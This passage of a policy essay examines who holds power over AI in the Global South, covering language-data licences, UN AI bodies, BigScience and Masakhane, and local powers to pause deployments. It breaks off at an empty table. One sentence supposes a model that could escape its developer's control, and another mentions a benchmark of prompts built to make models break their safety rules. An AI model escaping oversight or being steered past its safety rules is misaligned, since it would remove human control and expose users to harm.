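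It would be unfair to hold only the new licences to this standard, because under CC0 someone also decides for the community, often the funder. Even an imperfect consultation gives speakers more influence than a funding rule they never see. A dataset owner can also limit its claim to the recordings it holds, rather than present its terms as the will of everyone who speaks the language.

### WAXAL and the Gates coalition

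Google released WAXAL, a speech dataset named after the Wolof word for "speak", on more open terms. It contains about 2,300 hours of transcribed speech, in which people describe pictures in their own words, and nearly 12,000 hours without transcripts. *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) describes the dataset as covering 27 African languages and having a "highly permissive license".

African universities and community organisations collected the speech and keep ownership of it, according to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*. Ownership lets them earn credit, publish the recordings elsewhere or sell an expanded version on different terms, but they cannot charge for the published version, turn a user away or withdraw it. They also gain experience and research capacity, which may last longer than any fee. The African literary magazine Brittle Paper, in *Speech Data for 21 African Languages Is Now Open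 Access* (2026), welcomed the release for providing something that had not existed before. But it shared the capacity objection to openness and concluded that infrastructure alone "doesn't redistribute power".

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to help an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. In *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the foundation promises an "open language layer", a shared store of data that every builder can use under open licences. It also promises to protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty, and to return value to communities through local ownership.

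The coalition's 60 partners already do this in different ways. They include Google, with the WAXAL dataset; the Mozilla Data Collective; and Lelapa, whose licence charges foreign companies. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), Mark Suzman, who heads the Gates Foundation, said details such as governance were still being settled. A secretariat will track what each partner has committed to do.

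Open licences are compatible with data sovereignty if the community itself decides to open its data. Sovereignty is the right to decide, and a community that understands the terms may well choose CC BY because it wants as many tools as possible to be built with its data. But it then gives up much of its control, because it cannot later exclude a company or charge a fee. Consent to an open licence therefore has to be better informed than consent to a single project. Speakers should know that in 20 years a company may be selling products made with their recordings.

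The two promises conflict when a community refuses an open licence. If the coalition funds only open datasets, a community that prefers NOODL must accept an open licence or lose the funding, and a poor community is hardly free to refuse. If the coalition also funds restricted data, some of its data will not be available to every builder on the same terms. The published commitment is to open "non-proprietary data", which might let communities keep some recordings out, but the Gates Foundation does not define the term.

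A partial solution is to publish some resources openly and restrict others. Tests are suitable for open release because a few hundred Dholuo questions reveal little about any speaker and let everyone check whether a company's model works. A community could keep its recordings private, train a speech model on them, and either publish the model or offer it as a paid service. Builders would get less than they would from the raw data, and the community would need engineers and computers. The coalition could pay for those, and Okorie and Omino have already asked funders to let each project choose its licence. If the coalition adopted that rule, it could keep both promises to most communities, though it might take longer to reach 3.4 billion people.

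## Who holds decision power in AI governance

A community that licenses its own recordings controls only those recordings. Other people decide which models companies may sell, what public money pays for and which risks regulators treat as urgent. Developing countries now attend more of the meetings about such decisions, but attendance does not guarantee them any power over the outcome.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry plans to put a chatbot in its clinics, and an association of Maasai speakers fears that it will give them bad advice. The association could have five kinds of power:

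- If the ministry consults it, officials ask for its opinion and may ignore it.
- If it holds a seat, a representative attends the meetings, reads the drafts and can argue with the others before they decide.
- If it holds a vote, its agreement or refusal counts towards the result.
- If it controls the budget, alone or with others, it can make the ministry pay for Maasai speech data before the launch.
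- If it can stop the deployment, it can keep the chatbot out of the clinics or get it switched off.

These levels are not strictly ranked. A judge can stop a system without attending any meetings about it, and a vote gives a participant little power in a body that makes no decisions. Grading a body therefore requires asking both what participants can do inside it and what the body can do about an AI platform.

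### Png's three roles

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, warns of a "paradox of participation", in which a process can include many people from poorer countries and still leave the harms they came to discuss unchanged. Png sees inclusion as only a first step toward redistributing resources, control of the agenda and the power to decide, and proposes three roles through which people in the Global South could bring this about.

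One role for Global South groups in AI governance is to challenge institutions that exclude them, which they can do without an invitation. Png's example is Kenya's national digital identity system, which the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission fought in court. The Nubians, descendants of Sudanese soldiers who served the British, had long struggled to get identity papers. In January 2020 the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and GPS locations for the system, and allowed the rest of it to proceed only once proper regulations were in place. The system was a database rather than an AI platform, but a court could treat a ministry's chatbot the same way.

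Another role is to say what counts as harm. In South Africa, a government identity card reminds some citizens of the apartheid population register, which classified them by race. A privacy review based on a European checklist could easily miss this. Png also points out that expert committees exclude data labellers as "unskilled", although the labellers know the working conditions first-hand.

The last role is to supply other ways of governing. Some operate inside existing institutions, such as the budgeting programmes in Brazil that give residents a say over public spending. Others are alliances between governments, such as the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries at the UN. Communities also build their own, and Te Hiku Media's licence would be an example.

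Png's paper surveys ideas and does not test which role gets results. The claim that participation has a poor record comes from research on development projects, not on AI. Png also slightly overstates the case by suggesting that the people at the site of a harm are the ones who know the solution. A patient may know that a chatbot misunderstood her but not why. The more modest claim that nobody can define the harm properly without her is enough to justify giving her a seat.

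### Recognitive and procedural consensus

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital co-operation. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue for two principles to guide it in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Mollema, a philosopher, later wrote about "generative hermeneutical erasure".

Gwagwa and Mollema start from the premise that the European Union, the United States and China shape the rules and products that everyone else imports. For example, a company in Accra that wants European customers has to follow European law, which Ghanaians had no part in writing. Gwagwa and Mollema object that this law is imposed and that the imposition leaves out local ideas of harm, but they do not say that the law is bad.

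Recognitive consensus means that states first agree on which benefits and harms matter, and accept that these differ between places. Gwagwa and Mollema give data rights as an example. Western law mostly protects individuals, so it may not recognize the complaint of a community that regards its language recordings as a shared inheritance. Gwagwa and Mollema want the agreement to be broad and short on detail, because a detailed one would impose a single model again. They also want evidence, not who fears a risk, to decide its priority, so wealthy countries' worries about human extinction should be weighed against disinformation in Kenya on that basis.

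In procedural consensus, states agree on how to co-ordinate and set standards through an inclusive process that leaves room for regional adjustment. Recognition has to come first, because a committee can only standardise the problems on its list. If the list contains bioweapons and credit scoring but not the cloning of voices in small languages, even a fair committee will write no standard for it.

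Gwagwa and Mollema want the UN to regulate AI, or at least to steer its governance strongly. They reject the American policy scholar Cameron Kerry's view that the UN should only facilitate. This is the weakest part of their proposal because consensus and enforcement conflict. If every state must agree, the United States, where many AI companies are based, can block a rule those companies dislike. If a majority can impose the rule, there is no consensus, and the United States may ignore it.

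They accept that the Compact, as the product of an unequal world, probably falls short of their ideal, and they offer fallbacks. A country can develop its own AI or restrict foreign systems in high-risk decisions. Such restrictions let a government stop deployments without anyone else's consent.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General picked 40 of them for their expertise, also considering discipline, gender and geography, and allowed no more than two of any nationality.

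The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each member's country. The table sorts the members by the UN's regional groups for elections and counts the United States with the Western group.

| Regional group | Member states | Panel members | Panel members per ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1.3 |
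| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 5.2 |

The Western group has about three times as many members per state as any other, and its lead grows when members are counted by where they live. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found that nine members were based in the United States and only three in Africa. Rita Orji of Nigeria, for instance, teaches in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton. One of the three in Africa, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Kherroubi Garcia sees this as part of Africa's brain drain but reasonably adds that people who emigrate keep their knowledge of home.

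The panel does include people who have worked on the problems described in earlier sections. Vukosi Marivate led the South African speech collection and co-founded Lelapa AI, and Leslie Teo leads Singapore's open models for South-East Asian languages. They can put language on the panel's agenda, which a written submission could not do.

States could vote on the panel's membership only as a whole list. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states recorded no vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member has a post at a state-owned bank.

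Members of the UN panel serve as individuals, so Tadesse does not speak for Ethiopia. They elect their own chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and UN officials cannot change their findings. Members therefore have votes within the panel, but the panel sets no rules, makes no grants and cannot stop anything. Its power is to describe the problem, which is close to what Gwagwa and Mollema mean by recognition.

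### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same Assembly resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every government. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue, the first session drew over 3,000 participants to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next one, in New York in May 2027. The organisers had received 1,532 written submissions, more than half from Asia and Africa (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

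Kenya attended the Geneva meeting by right, which for small states is an improvement on the usual arrangement. Kenya also took part throughout the AI discussions at the 2026 summit of the G7, a club of rich democracies, as did India, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings, an American think tank. But they were there because France, the host, had invited them, and a later host need not do the same.

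Nobody had a vote, however, because the Dialogue ends with a summary that its chairs write and governments do not negotiate. The UN argues that this lets every country take part equally, free of the constraints of formal negotiation. That is plausible, since small delegations often lose out in long negotiations over text, but equal participation is also easier to achieve when countries are not deciding anything.

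Civil-society groups, companies and universities could send submissions, and accredited ones could attend. Each of the four main discussions had one chair from a government and one from outside government, so a few non-state participants held positions of some influence. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry helped selected participants from developing countries attend.

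Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the change in who speaks but think the format does not give less powerful participants what they need. They argue that researchers and communities have already documented many of the harms, and that another discussion will not produce enforcement. They also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and note that the United States stayed away.

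### Current AI

Current AI is a foundation for public-interest AI that launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025. It began with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2025). The French government led the effort, and other governments, including those of Morocco and Kenya, took part. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) also lists Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations as funders.

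Unlike the two UN bodies, Current AI controls a budget. One per cent of its starting fund is twenty times the first-year cost of the Nairobi farm-advice service. Current AI could finance the datasets and computing power that builders still have to find for themselves after an open release.

Current AI's decisions are harder for outsiders to influence than its stated aims suggest. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was looking for its first chief executive that July. Granted AI, a directory of grants, describes the foundation as funding work largely through partnerships and direct contact, with no published calls, eligibility rules or deadlines for 2026. Organisations in the Global South can receive money, and the directory considers them well within the foundation's scope. But a group in Kisumu with no contacts at the foundation has no open call to apply to.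 Funders also have more power than recipients because they decide which work is worth doing.

How much decision power the partner governments hold depends on whether partnership gives them a say over grants. Morocco, for example, shares control of a budget only if its officials help choose projects. Attending launches and signing agreements would give it representation without that control.

| Body | Power of Global South governments in it | Power of communities and campaigners in it | What it can do about a platform |
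|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | A vote | None beyond persuading a government | Create bodies and make recommendations |
| Scientific panel | A vote on the list of members | Informal consultation | Publish evidence |
| Global Dialogue | A seat | Consultation, or a seat with accreditation | Discuss it |
| G7 | A seat, if the host invites them | At most consultation | Co-ordinate its members' laws |
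| Current AI | A seat, possibly a share in the budget | They may receive grants | Pay for alternatives |
| Kenya's High Court | They appear as a party | They may bring a case | Stop a deployment in Kenya |

Of these bodies, only the national court can halt a system, and it is the only one in which a community's complaint can compel a decision.

### What campaigners and governments asked for in 2026

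Three days before the Geneva meeting, two civil-society networks published their demands. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the Global South Alliance also signed, asks the Dialogue to:

- end "AI extractivism", the taking of labour, minerals, land and data from the South with little return
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities
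- hold companies accountable for harm throughout their supply chains
- design rules for data that produce global equity
- invest in public computing power for the world

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle from climate treaties. It gives every country duties, with greater duties for those that did most to cause the problem and can best afford to solve it. Public computing power is a demand about budgets, and corporate accountability requires the power to stop or punish companies. None of the five headings mentions open models, and the campaigners are asking for things that open release does not provide.

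In September, 128 delegations raised AI at the UN General Assembly, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. At a Security Council session attended by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in making.

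Governments agreed that they wanted more influence, but for different purposes. The table draws on *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

| Government | Position | What it implies for decision power |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, soon | Shared rules that could bind companies through their governments |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | A say for every state, whatever its size |
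| India | Each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem | Control at home rather than in a world body |
| DR Congo | The UN Dialogue and a fund for building skills and capacity | A seat, and access to a budget |
| Nigeria | AI as a tool for health, farming and schools; no surrender to "paranoia" | Resistance to rules that put risk first |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies using AI agents | Less power for any government to stop a deployment |

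Türkiye and Argentina want opposite things, and giving each a vote would not reconcile them. India and Barbados disagree about where decisions should be made. The Group of 77 is also divided. Uruguay, speaking for the group, regretted the call for a vote on the scientific panel, but Paraguay, a member, then voted against the panel.

Pakistan took a position between the camps. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said he took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The worry is that under a slowdown, countries that already have the strongest models would keep them and the rest would have to ask for access. The American suspension of Anthropic's models in June had just shown how one government can cut others off.

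The warning is also relevant to openness. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, backed by 22 leaders, for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards. If such tests delayed or prevented the release of open weights, developers like Sunbird in Uganda would lose newer models to build on. Dar did not reject safety testing, so the disagreement is mainly about who would run the tests and decide who passes.

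### Whether a state's seat is a community's voice

A sceptic could object that these governments do not speak for the people this argument is about. Kenya, for example, is represented in Geneva by the government that Nubian campaigners took to court. A government may also invoke sovereignty to justify surveillance or the suppression of a minority language, so giving it more power could leave its minorities worse off. Gwagwa and Mollema acknowledge this problem, as does Png, who notes that indigenous peoples' claims to control their data often conflict with the state's.

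A state's seat is still useful, even though the objection shows that it is not enough. Someone has to represent Kenya when governments write trade rules or safety standards, and the alternative to a Kenyan official is usually an American or European one, who is even less likely to know what Maasai speakers need. A state can also do things that a community can't, such as refuse to buy a system or fine a company.

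Some international bodies give people other than government officials a formal role. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each may vote independently. Indigenous organisations nominate half of the 16 members of the UN's forum on indigenous issues, though the forum only advises. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to have similar formal routes for evidence from affected communities to shape its priorities.

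Civil-society groups also represent people imperfectly. Nobody elected the two networks behind the July statement, and the people who reach Geneva tend to be those who speak English, hold a passport and have a donor's support. Under the all-affected principle, a patient in a rural clinic has a stronger claim to influence than a professional campaigner who lives far away. Keeping several routes to influence open, including courts, is therefore safer than choosing one representative for a whole people.

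### Whether wider participation slows urgent rules

The other objection is that global negotiation is too slow. States agreed in the Compact to hold a global dialogue on AI, but the first session took place 22 months later, lasted two days and adopted no rules. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. If a new model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, waiting for 193 governments to agree would be reckless. Only a few countries have companies that build such models, so a small group could act faster.

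This is a strong argument for rules on the most dangerous models, but the record does not show that small countries caused the delay. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and the panel presented a preliminary report less than a year later, within five months of its members' appointment. The strongest resistance came from the United States, where President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax" in September. Excluding small countries such as Barbados would not have changed his position, though a smaller forum outside the UN might have a better chance of including his government.

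Supporters of wider participation also dispute which problems are urgent. Gwagwa and Mollema argue that disinformation does more damage where regulators and fact-checkers are weak, so a rule that US policymakers consider secondary may be urgent in Kenya. A government that had no part in setting a safety standard also has less reason to enforce it on an open model that anyone in the country can download.

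The two aims conflict less if a small group can set emergency limits on the most powerful models, but those limits expire unless a wider body renews them. This would also address part of Pakistan's concern, because a temporary restriction is harder to turn into permanent control. The powerful states would still have to accept a deadline, and they may not.

None of this is a reason to delay everyday decisions. A clinic in Narok can decide whether to use a chatbot without agreement among 193 states, and consulting its patients might take a few weeks.

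### What open meetings and published documents change

The UN has published the submissions to the Dialogue, the chairs' summary and the names of those who paid for participants' travel. Public records like these let outsiders check the process. Kherroubi Garcia could count the panel's members again by where they live because their details were public, and anyone can see which states voted against the panel.

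Publication also lets readers trace what happened to a demand. The UN lists four areas of convergence in the chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the gaps in resources between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for co-operation. The campaigners' call for computing power is only faintly reflected in the second, which mentions investment and access to technology, and their call to hold companies accountable has no clear counterpart. The Global Digital Justice Forum can show this and use it in its next campaign, but no one is required to respond.

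Openness about how decisions are made can matter more than openness about the results. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the British delegate asked its members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the method. An African member whose point was dropped from a draft could then show whether the panel had followed its own rules. Current AI could similarly publish how it chooses projects, which would help groups without connections even if the same people kept making the choices.

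The drafting of the open-source AI definition and the Delhi summit's declaration had already shown that an open process or a long list of endorsers does not necessarily change who benefits. Access to documents does not give anyone a vote or a budget, and a small UN mission may not have the staff to read 1,532 submissions.

Publishing a model's weights can even make it harder for authorities to stop its use. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Regulators cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. They would have to act against whoever uses the model, such as a hospital or a ministry. This brings the decision closer to the people affected, since a Kenyan court has more power over a Kenyan clinic than over a company in California or Hangzhou.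 But the Maasai association would have to find every clinic that had installed the chatbot, and some clinics might not know which model it runs on.

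## What inclusion requires in practice

Including people in the Global South means changing how a platform team makes decisions as well as what it publishes. Two volunteer projects have tried this on a large scale. BigScience brought together researchers from 38 countries to build one multilingual model, and Masakhane helps speakers of African languages build tools for their own languages.

### BigScience and BLOOM

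BigScience began in January 2021 with a request for computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and released its 176-billion-parameter model, BLOOM, in July 2022. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (*BigScience*, 2022) could trace contributions to the released work from 365 of them. The largest group lived in the United States, and the only African countries the paper names are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana.

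BLOOM's organisers contacted universities, national libraries and campaign groups while the project's goals were still open. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project started with eight of the world's largest languages. On the advice of language communities, it then expanded its coverage from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing.

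The finished corpus covered 46 languages. Twenty-two were from sub-Saharan Africa, but together they supplied only about 435 megabytes of the 1.61 terabytes, or 0.03 per cent, and more than half of that was Swahili. English made up 30 per cent. Basque, with under a million speakers, had five times as much text as the 22 African languages combined, and all the Kikuyu text was no longer than a short novel.

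BigScience also planned an international body through which people with rights over the text could set conditions for its use. It did not finish setting this up because the corpus had to be ready for fixed supercomputer dates. It asked some publishers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and kept its sources separate so that it could respect the terms of each. It could redistribute 223 of the 498 datasets, and researchers could apply to study the rest.

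BLOOM did poorly in later tests in African languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) gave a small, seven-billion-parameter version an average score of 21.7 in African languages, against 59.0 for GPT-4o. The BLOOM model scored 24.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options, no better than guessing. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained mostly on English, averaged 22.5. The small BLOOM model also did badly in English, and the test did not include the full-size one, so the results cannot show how a BLOOM model with more resources would have done.

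BLOOM has probably had more influence as an example than as a product. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits BigScience with pioneering the Responsible AI License, which lets developers publish a model while forbidding certain uses. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French open model, calls BigScience an inspiration for every open language-model project that followed. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained the model, but the wider participation also produced other work, including a catalogue of 252 text sources and at least 16 papers.

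### Masakhane

Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, started at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference. The project's first aim was machine translation for African languages. *Masakhane* (2020) describes the project as a continent-wide, open-source effort that works online.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that anyone could join without qualifications. People without research training could take part in every stage, and they learned from tutorials that used Google's online computing service. Members voted on meeting agendas, and experienced researchers from abroad acted as mentors. Someone who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could end up training a model. Within about a year, the project had more than 400 participants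 from at least 20 countries.

The participants published 46 benchmarks, most of them for translating English into 39 African languages. Each contributor picked the languages they cared about. Some also collected text. One Namibian member held sessions with speakers of Damara to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers, and a translator at the South African parliament helped the group get access to parliament's multilingual records.

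Speakers also found faults that the automatic scores had not shown. Most of the models had learned from Jehovah's Witnesses publications, and the developers had tested them on similar text. Eleven volunteers then took ten days to correct 707 translations of a Covid-19 survey and of public talks. The Dholuo model had scored 34.3 on religious text on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On the talks it scored 7.9, even though the reference was the volunteers' corrected version of its own output, which usually raises a model's score.

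Nekoto and colleagues present the project as an experiment in participatory research. Their evidence shows that untrained speakers can do useful work, but with no comparison group, they can't tell whether those speakers do it better or more cheaply than professionals would.

Masakhane now also has a funded organisation, the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Its director, Chenai Chair, told a panel in February 2026 that contributors receive credit as co-authors of research papers, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026). The hub's Project Echo, a partnership with the Gates Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre, supports African-language AI tools for women's health and income.

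Masakhane researchers have also begun to ask which languages are ready for AI safety tests. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) sorts languages into four groups by available data, model performance, national AI policy and number of speakers. Apart from Nigerian Pidgin, any language missing from a widely used translation test goes into the lowest group, so only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages can rank higher. The ranking should help funders plan, and the report also recommends that they invest in the neglected languages. But ranking languages differs from the early practice of letting members choose, and a funder in a hurry could use the ranking to justify supporting the languages that are already ahead.

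### Unpaid, late or symbolic participation

Critics warn that participation can become another way of using people. In "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They argue that much of what AI developers call participation is unrecognised work, and that a one-off consultation can legitimise a decision the developer has already made. In "Power to the People?" (2022), which discusses Masakhane among its cases, Abeba Birhane and colleagues ask who benefits from participation and whether participants can change anything. They also warn that companies can co-opt it.

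BigScience can be criticized on some of these grounds. Most of the 24 people who answered its closing survey had taken part without pay, and some wanted more funding and complained about the dominance of English. The project had no legal entity, so it could not pay contributors or cover their expenses. Participants were involved early in choosing the languages but too late in the work on the data-governance body. Speakers had real control over the sources for their language, but a language with less than a megabyte of text gains little from being included.

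Paying contributors would answer some of the criticism, but it isn't right for everyone. Volunteers who choose the goal, learn a skill and become co-authors of the paper get something in return, as many in Masakhane did. Someone who reads out sentences for another person's project is doing a job and should be paid. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of Nigerian speech, paid more than 250 speakers 15 dollars each for about 250 sentences because the project was considered too large to rely on volunteers.

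*Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a project to build speech data for a language of southern Peru. A local community group was a partner from the planning stage, and volunteers received certificates and vouchers. The volunteers had checked 30.5 of the 34.8 hours of read sentences but only about 5 of the 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech. Spontaneous speech is harder to check, so a project that relies on volunteers may not have enough help with its most valuable data.

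Inviting people earlier addresses the complaint that they are involved too late, but for their participation to be more than symbolic, they need the power to make at least one decision even if the team disagrees.

### Six requirements for a platform team

The table turns these lessons into minimum steps. The costs are for one Kenyan language in the first year.

| Stage | Minimum action | What an outsider can check | Rough cost | How it becomes a formality |
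|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Speakers help to set the purpose before the team signs a funding contract | Dated minutes, and a plan that changed because of them | Two board meetings, about $2,000 | The meeting takes place after the funder has fixed the languages |
| Data | Speakers help to choose what to record, and the team pays for hours worked | Published pay rates, and hours of speech by dialect, age and sex | About $29,000 | A few pages of text put the language on the "supported" list |
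| Labelling and tests | Speakers write questions and rank answers under guidelines they can change | A test written locally, with scores and the raters' disagreements | About $14,000 | Speakers only translate questions from English |
| Release | The team states what works and what fails in each language | A speaker can repeat the test on an ordinary phone | A week's work, about $400 | The list of languages has no scores beside it |
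| Revenue | A written agreement sets the community's share and who receives it | A yearly account of income and payments | The agreed share | The promise covers only profits, and the company reports none |
| After launch | A community board can pause the service | A yearly drill in which the board orders a pause and the service stops within a day | About $12,000 a year | The board can only advise |

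Funding comes with conditions that can fix a project's mandate before outsiders join, so its meeting minutes matter. BigScience's organisers invited outsiders early, but they had already asked for computing time to train a very large language model, so proposing a dictionary instead would not have made sense. Having speakers of a language on the team helps. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) covers Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo because these were its researchers' home languages. But this method, like BigScience's rule of three fluent participants, leaves out languages that no researcher speaks.

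Even a careful team can lose useful information when it cleans its data. The same Kenyan team replaced words from other languages when it transcribed conversations, because mixed speech was outside the project's scope. Patients in a clinic will probably mix Kalenjin with Swahili, so a team building for them should keep the words from both languages. A speaker reading a sample of transcripts would notice the loss, which the number of published hours would not show.

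So many tests are translations partly because translation is cheap. Adelani and colleagues paid $549.78 to have 1,020 items translated in South Africa, about 54 cents each, and $355.86 in Nigeria. They also picked subjects they considered culturally neutral, such as elementary mathematics and international law. Those subjects are sensible for comparing languages, but they test little local knowledge. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), which presents models adapted to 16 African languages, calls for tests based on African knowledge. Such tests cost more because people have to come up with the questions and agree on the answers.

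Before releasing a model, a team should be willing to remove a language from its supported list. If the model understands half of what Maasai speakers say, telling them it is "not yet usable in Maasai" serves them better than listing Maasai as supported.

Dividing a share of revenue among all speakers of a language rarely makes sense. Five per cent of 100,000 dollars in sales is 5,000 dollars, or a tenth of a cent for each of the five million speakers of Dholuo. The board should choose how to spend the money, which could pay for new recordings or the board's meetings. The licences compared earlier offer several ways to write a benefit-sharing agreement, from NOODL's negotiated benefits to Esethu's fees.

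The drill is the most useful test in the table because it shows whether the board can stop a deployment or only has a right to be consulted. Lockwood (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Equity Bias*, warning that measuring fairness can turn into a compliance exercise and proposing a design process whose last stage is continuing accountability. Lockwood's example is the algorithm that set English A-level grades in 2020, which marked down pupils from poorer schools. Officials defended it as fair and objective, and changed course only after protests.

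### What helps or blocks adoption

People may not use a platform even if it meets all six requirements. According to Microsoft, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North.

Kapur and Rosenberg, in *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report for the American think tank New America, investigate the reasons through interviews, surveys and case studies. They have four main findings:

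- Fit with the systems people already use matters more than a model's benchmark scores.
- Technical work alone cannot close the gap, because adoption depends on the whole society.
- Scarcity also produces useful inventions, such as models that run on local devices and data collection in which communities take part.
- The gaps are widest for people who are already excluded, particularly women, and tend to compound.

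This design works well for explaining how a project succeeds or fails, but less well for measuring how often each obstacle is decisive. Projects that never started are also harder to find and interview.

Other studies list similar obstacles. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* identifies 60 possible barriers in poorer countries from a literature scan, the team's judgement and 13 expert interviews. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* cites weaknesses in electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that builders, operators and regulators can mean different things by "impact" or "benchmark", which delays purchases, and that organisations hesitate when nobody is clearly responsible for a system.

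Openness lowers some of these barriers more than others. African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). Open weights help with all three, but they don't supply electricity to a clinic or settle who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. A platform team should therefore test its chatbot in a working clinic, with the usual staff, phones and power cuts, before it spends more money on improving scores.

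### A local authority that can pause a rollout

A community board can stop a service only if the company or ministry has agreed to give it that power. Gyan Prakash Tripathi, who co-wrote a research synthesis on data governance, proposes a stronger rule in Nordmedia Network's *Pursuing Equitable Data Governance and Epistemic Justice–Oriented Research*. Platforms would have to assess how well their policies and features suit the place they plan to operate in. A designated local authority could then pause or prohibit a rollout that excludes people or creates security risks.

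With an ordinary impact assessment, a company can often describe the problems honestly, publish the document and launch anyway. Under Tripathi's proposal, a finding that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Maasai could keep it out of Kenyan clinics until the company fixed the problem.

The proposal is a response to what Tripathi calls "compliance overfit", in which regulators copy richer countries' rules without having the staff and skills those rules require. An assessment system could have the same problem, since a small regulator faced with hundreds of assessments may approve them all without reading them. It would do better to require assessments only for high-stakes uses, such as health and welfare, and to ask a few questions whose answers it can check.

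A government could also misuse the power, for example by pausing, before an election, a chatbot that answers questions about corruption. Time limits, published reasons and an appeal to a court would reduce that risk. Tripathi also sees public purchasing as a powerful lever. A health ministry could include the right to pause a system in its contract. This would need no new law but would cover only what the ministry buys.

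Safety and access are harder to reconcile. Tripathi wants minimum safety standards that companies must meet first in low-resource languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of prompts designed to make models break their safety rules, covers seven African languages but leaves out the least-resourced ones, because each language needs human translation, cultural adaptation and native speakers to check the results. If the authority demanded such a test for every language, speakers of the smallest ones might get no service. The authority could instead allow a limited trial in which a nurse who speaks the language hears every answer.

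### One model for everyone or many local ones

At the February panel, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for one global open model. Each region would digitise its cultural material, train a copy of the model on it using its own computers, and send back only the changes to the parameters. This method, called federated learning, keeps the data in the region. LeCun expects such a model to beat proprietary ones, because no company could get all that data. Saurabh Garg, a senior official in India's statistics ministry, preferred smaller models for particular fields, which need less power.

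On quality, the published scores favour large general models. Azime and colleagues compare models on seven tasks in 14 African languages:

| Model | Type | Average in African languages | Average in English |
|---|---|---|---|
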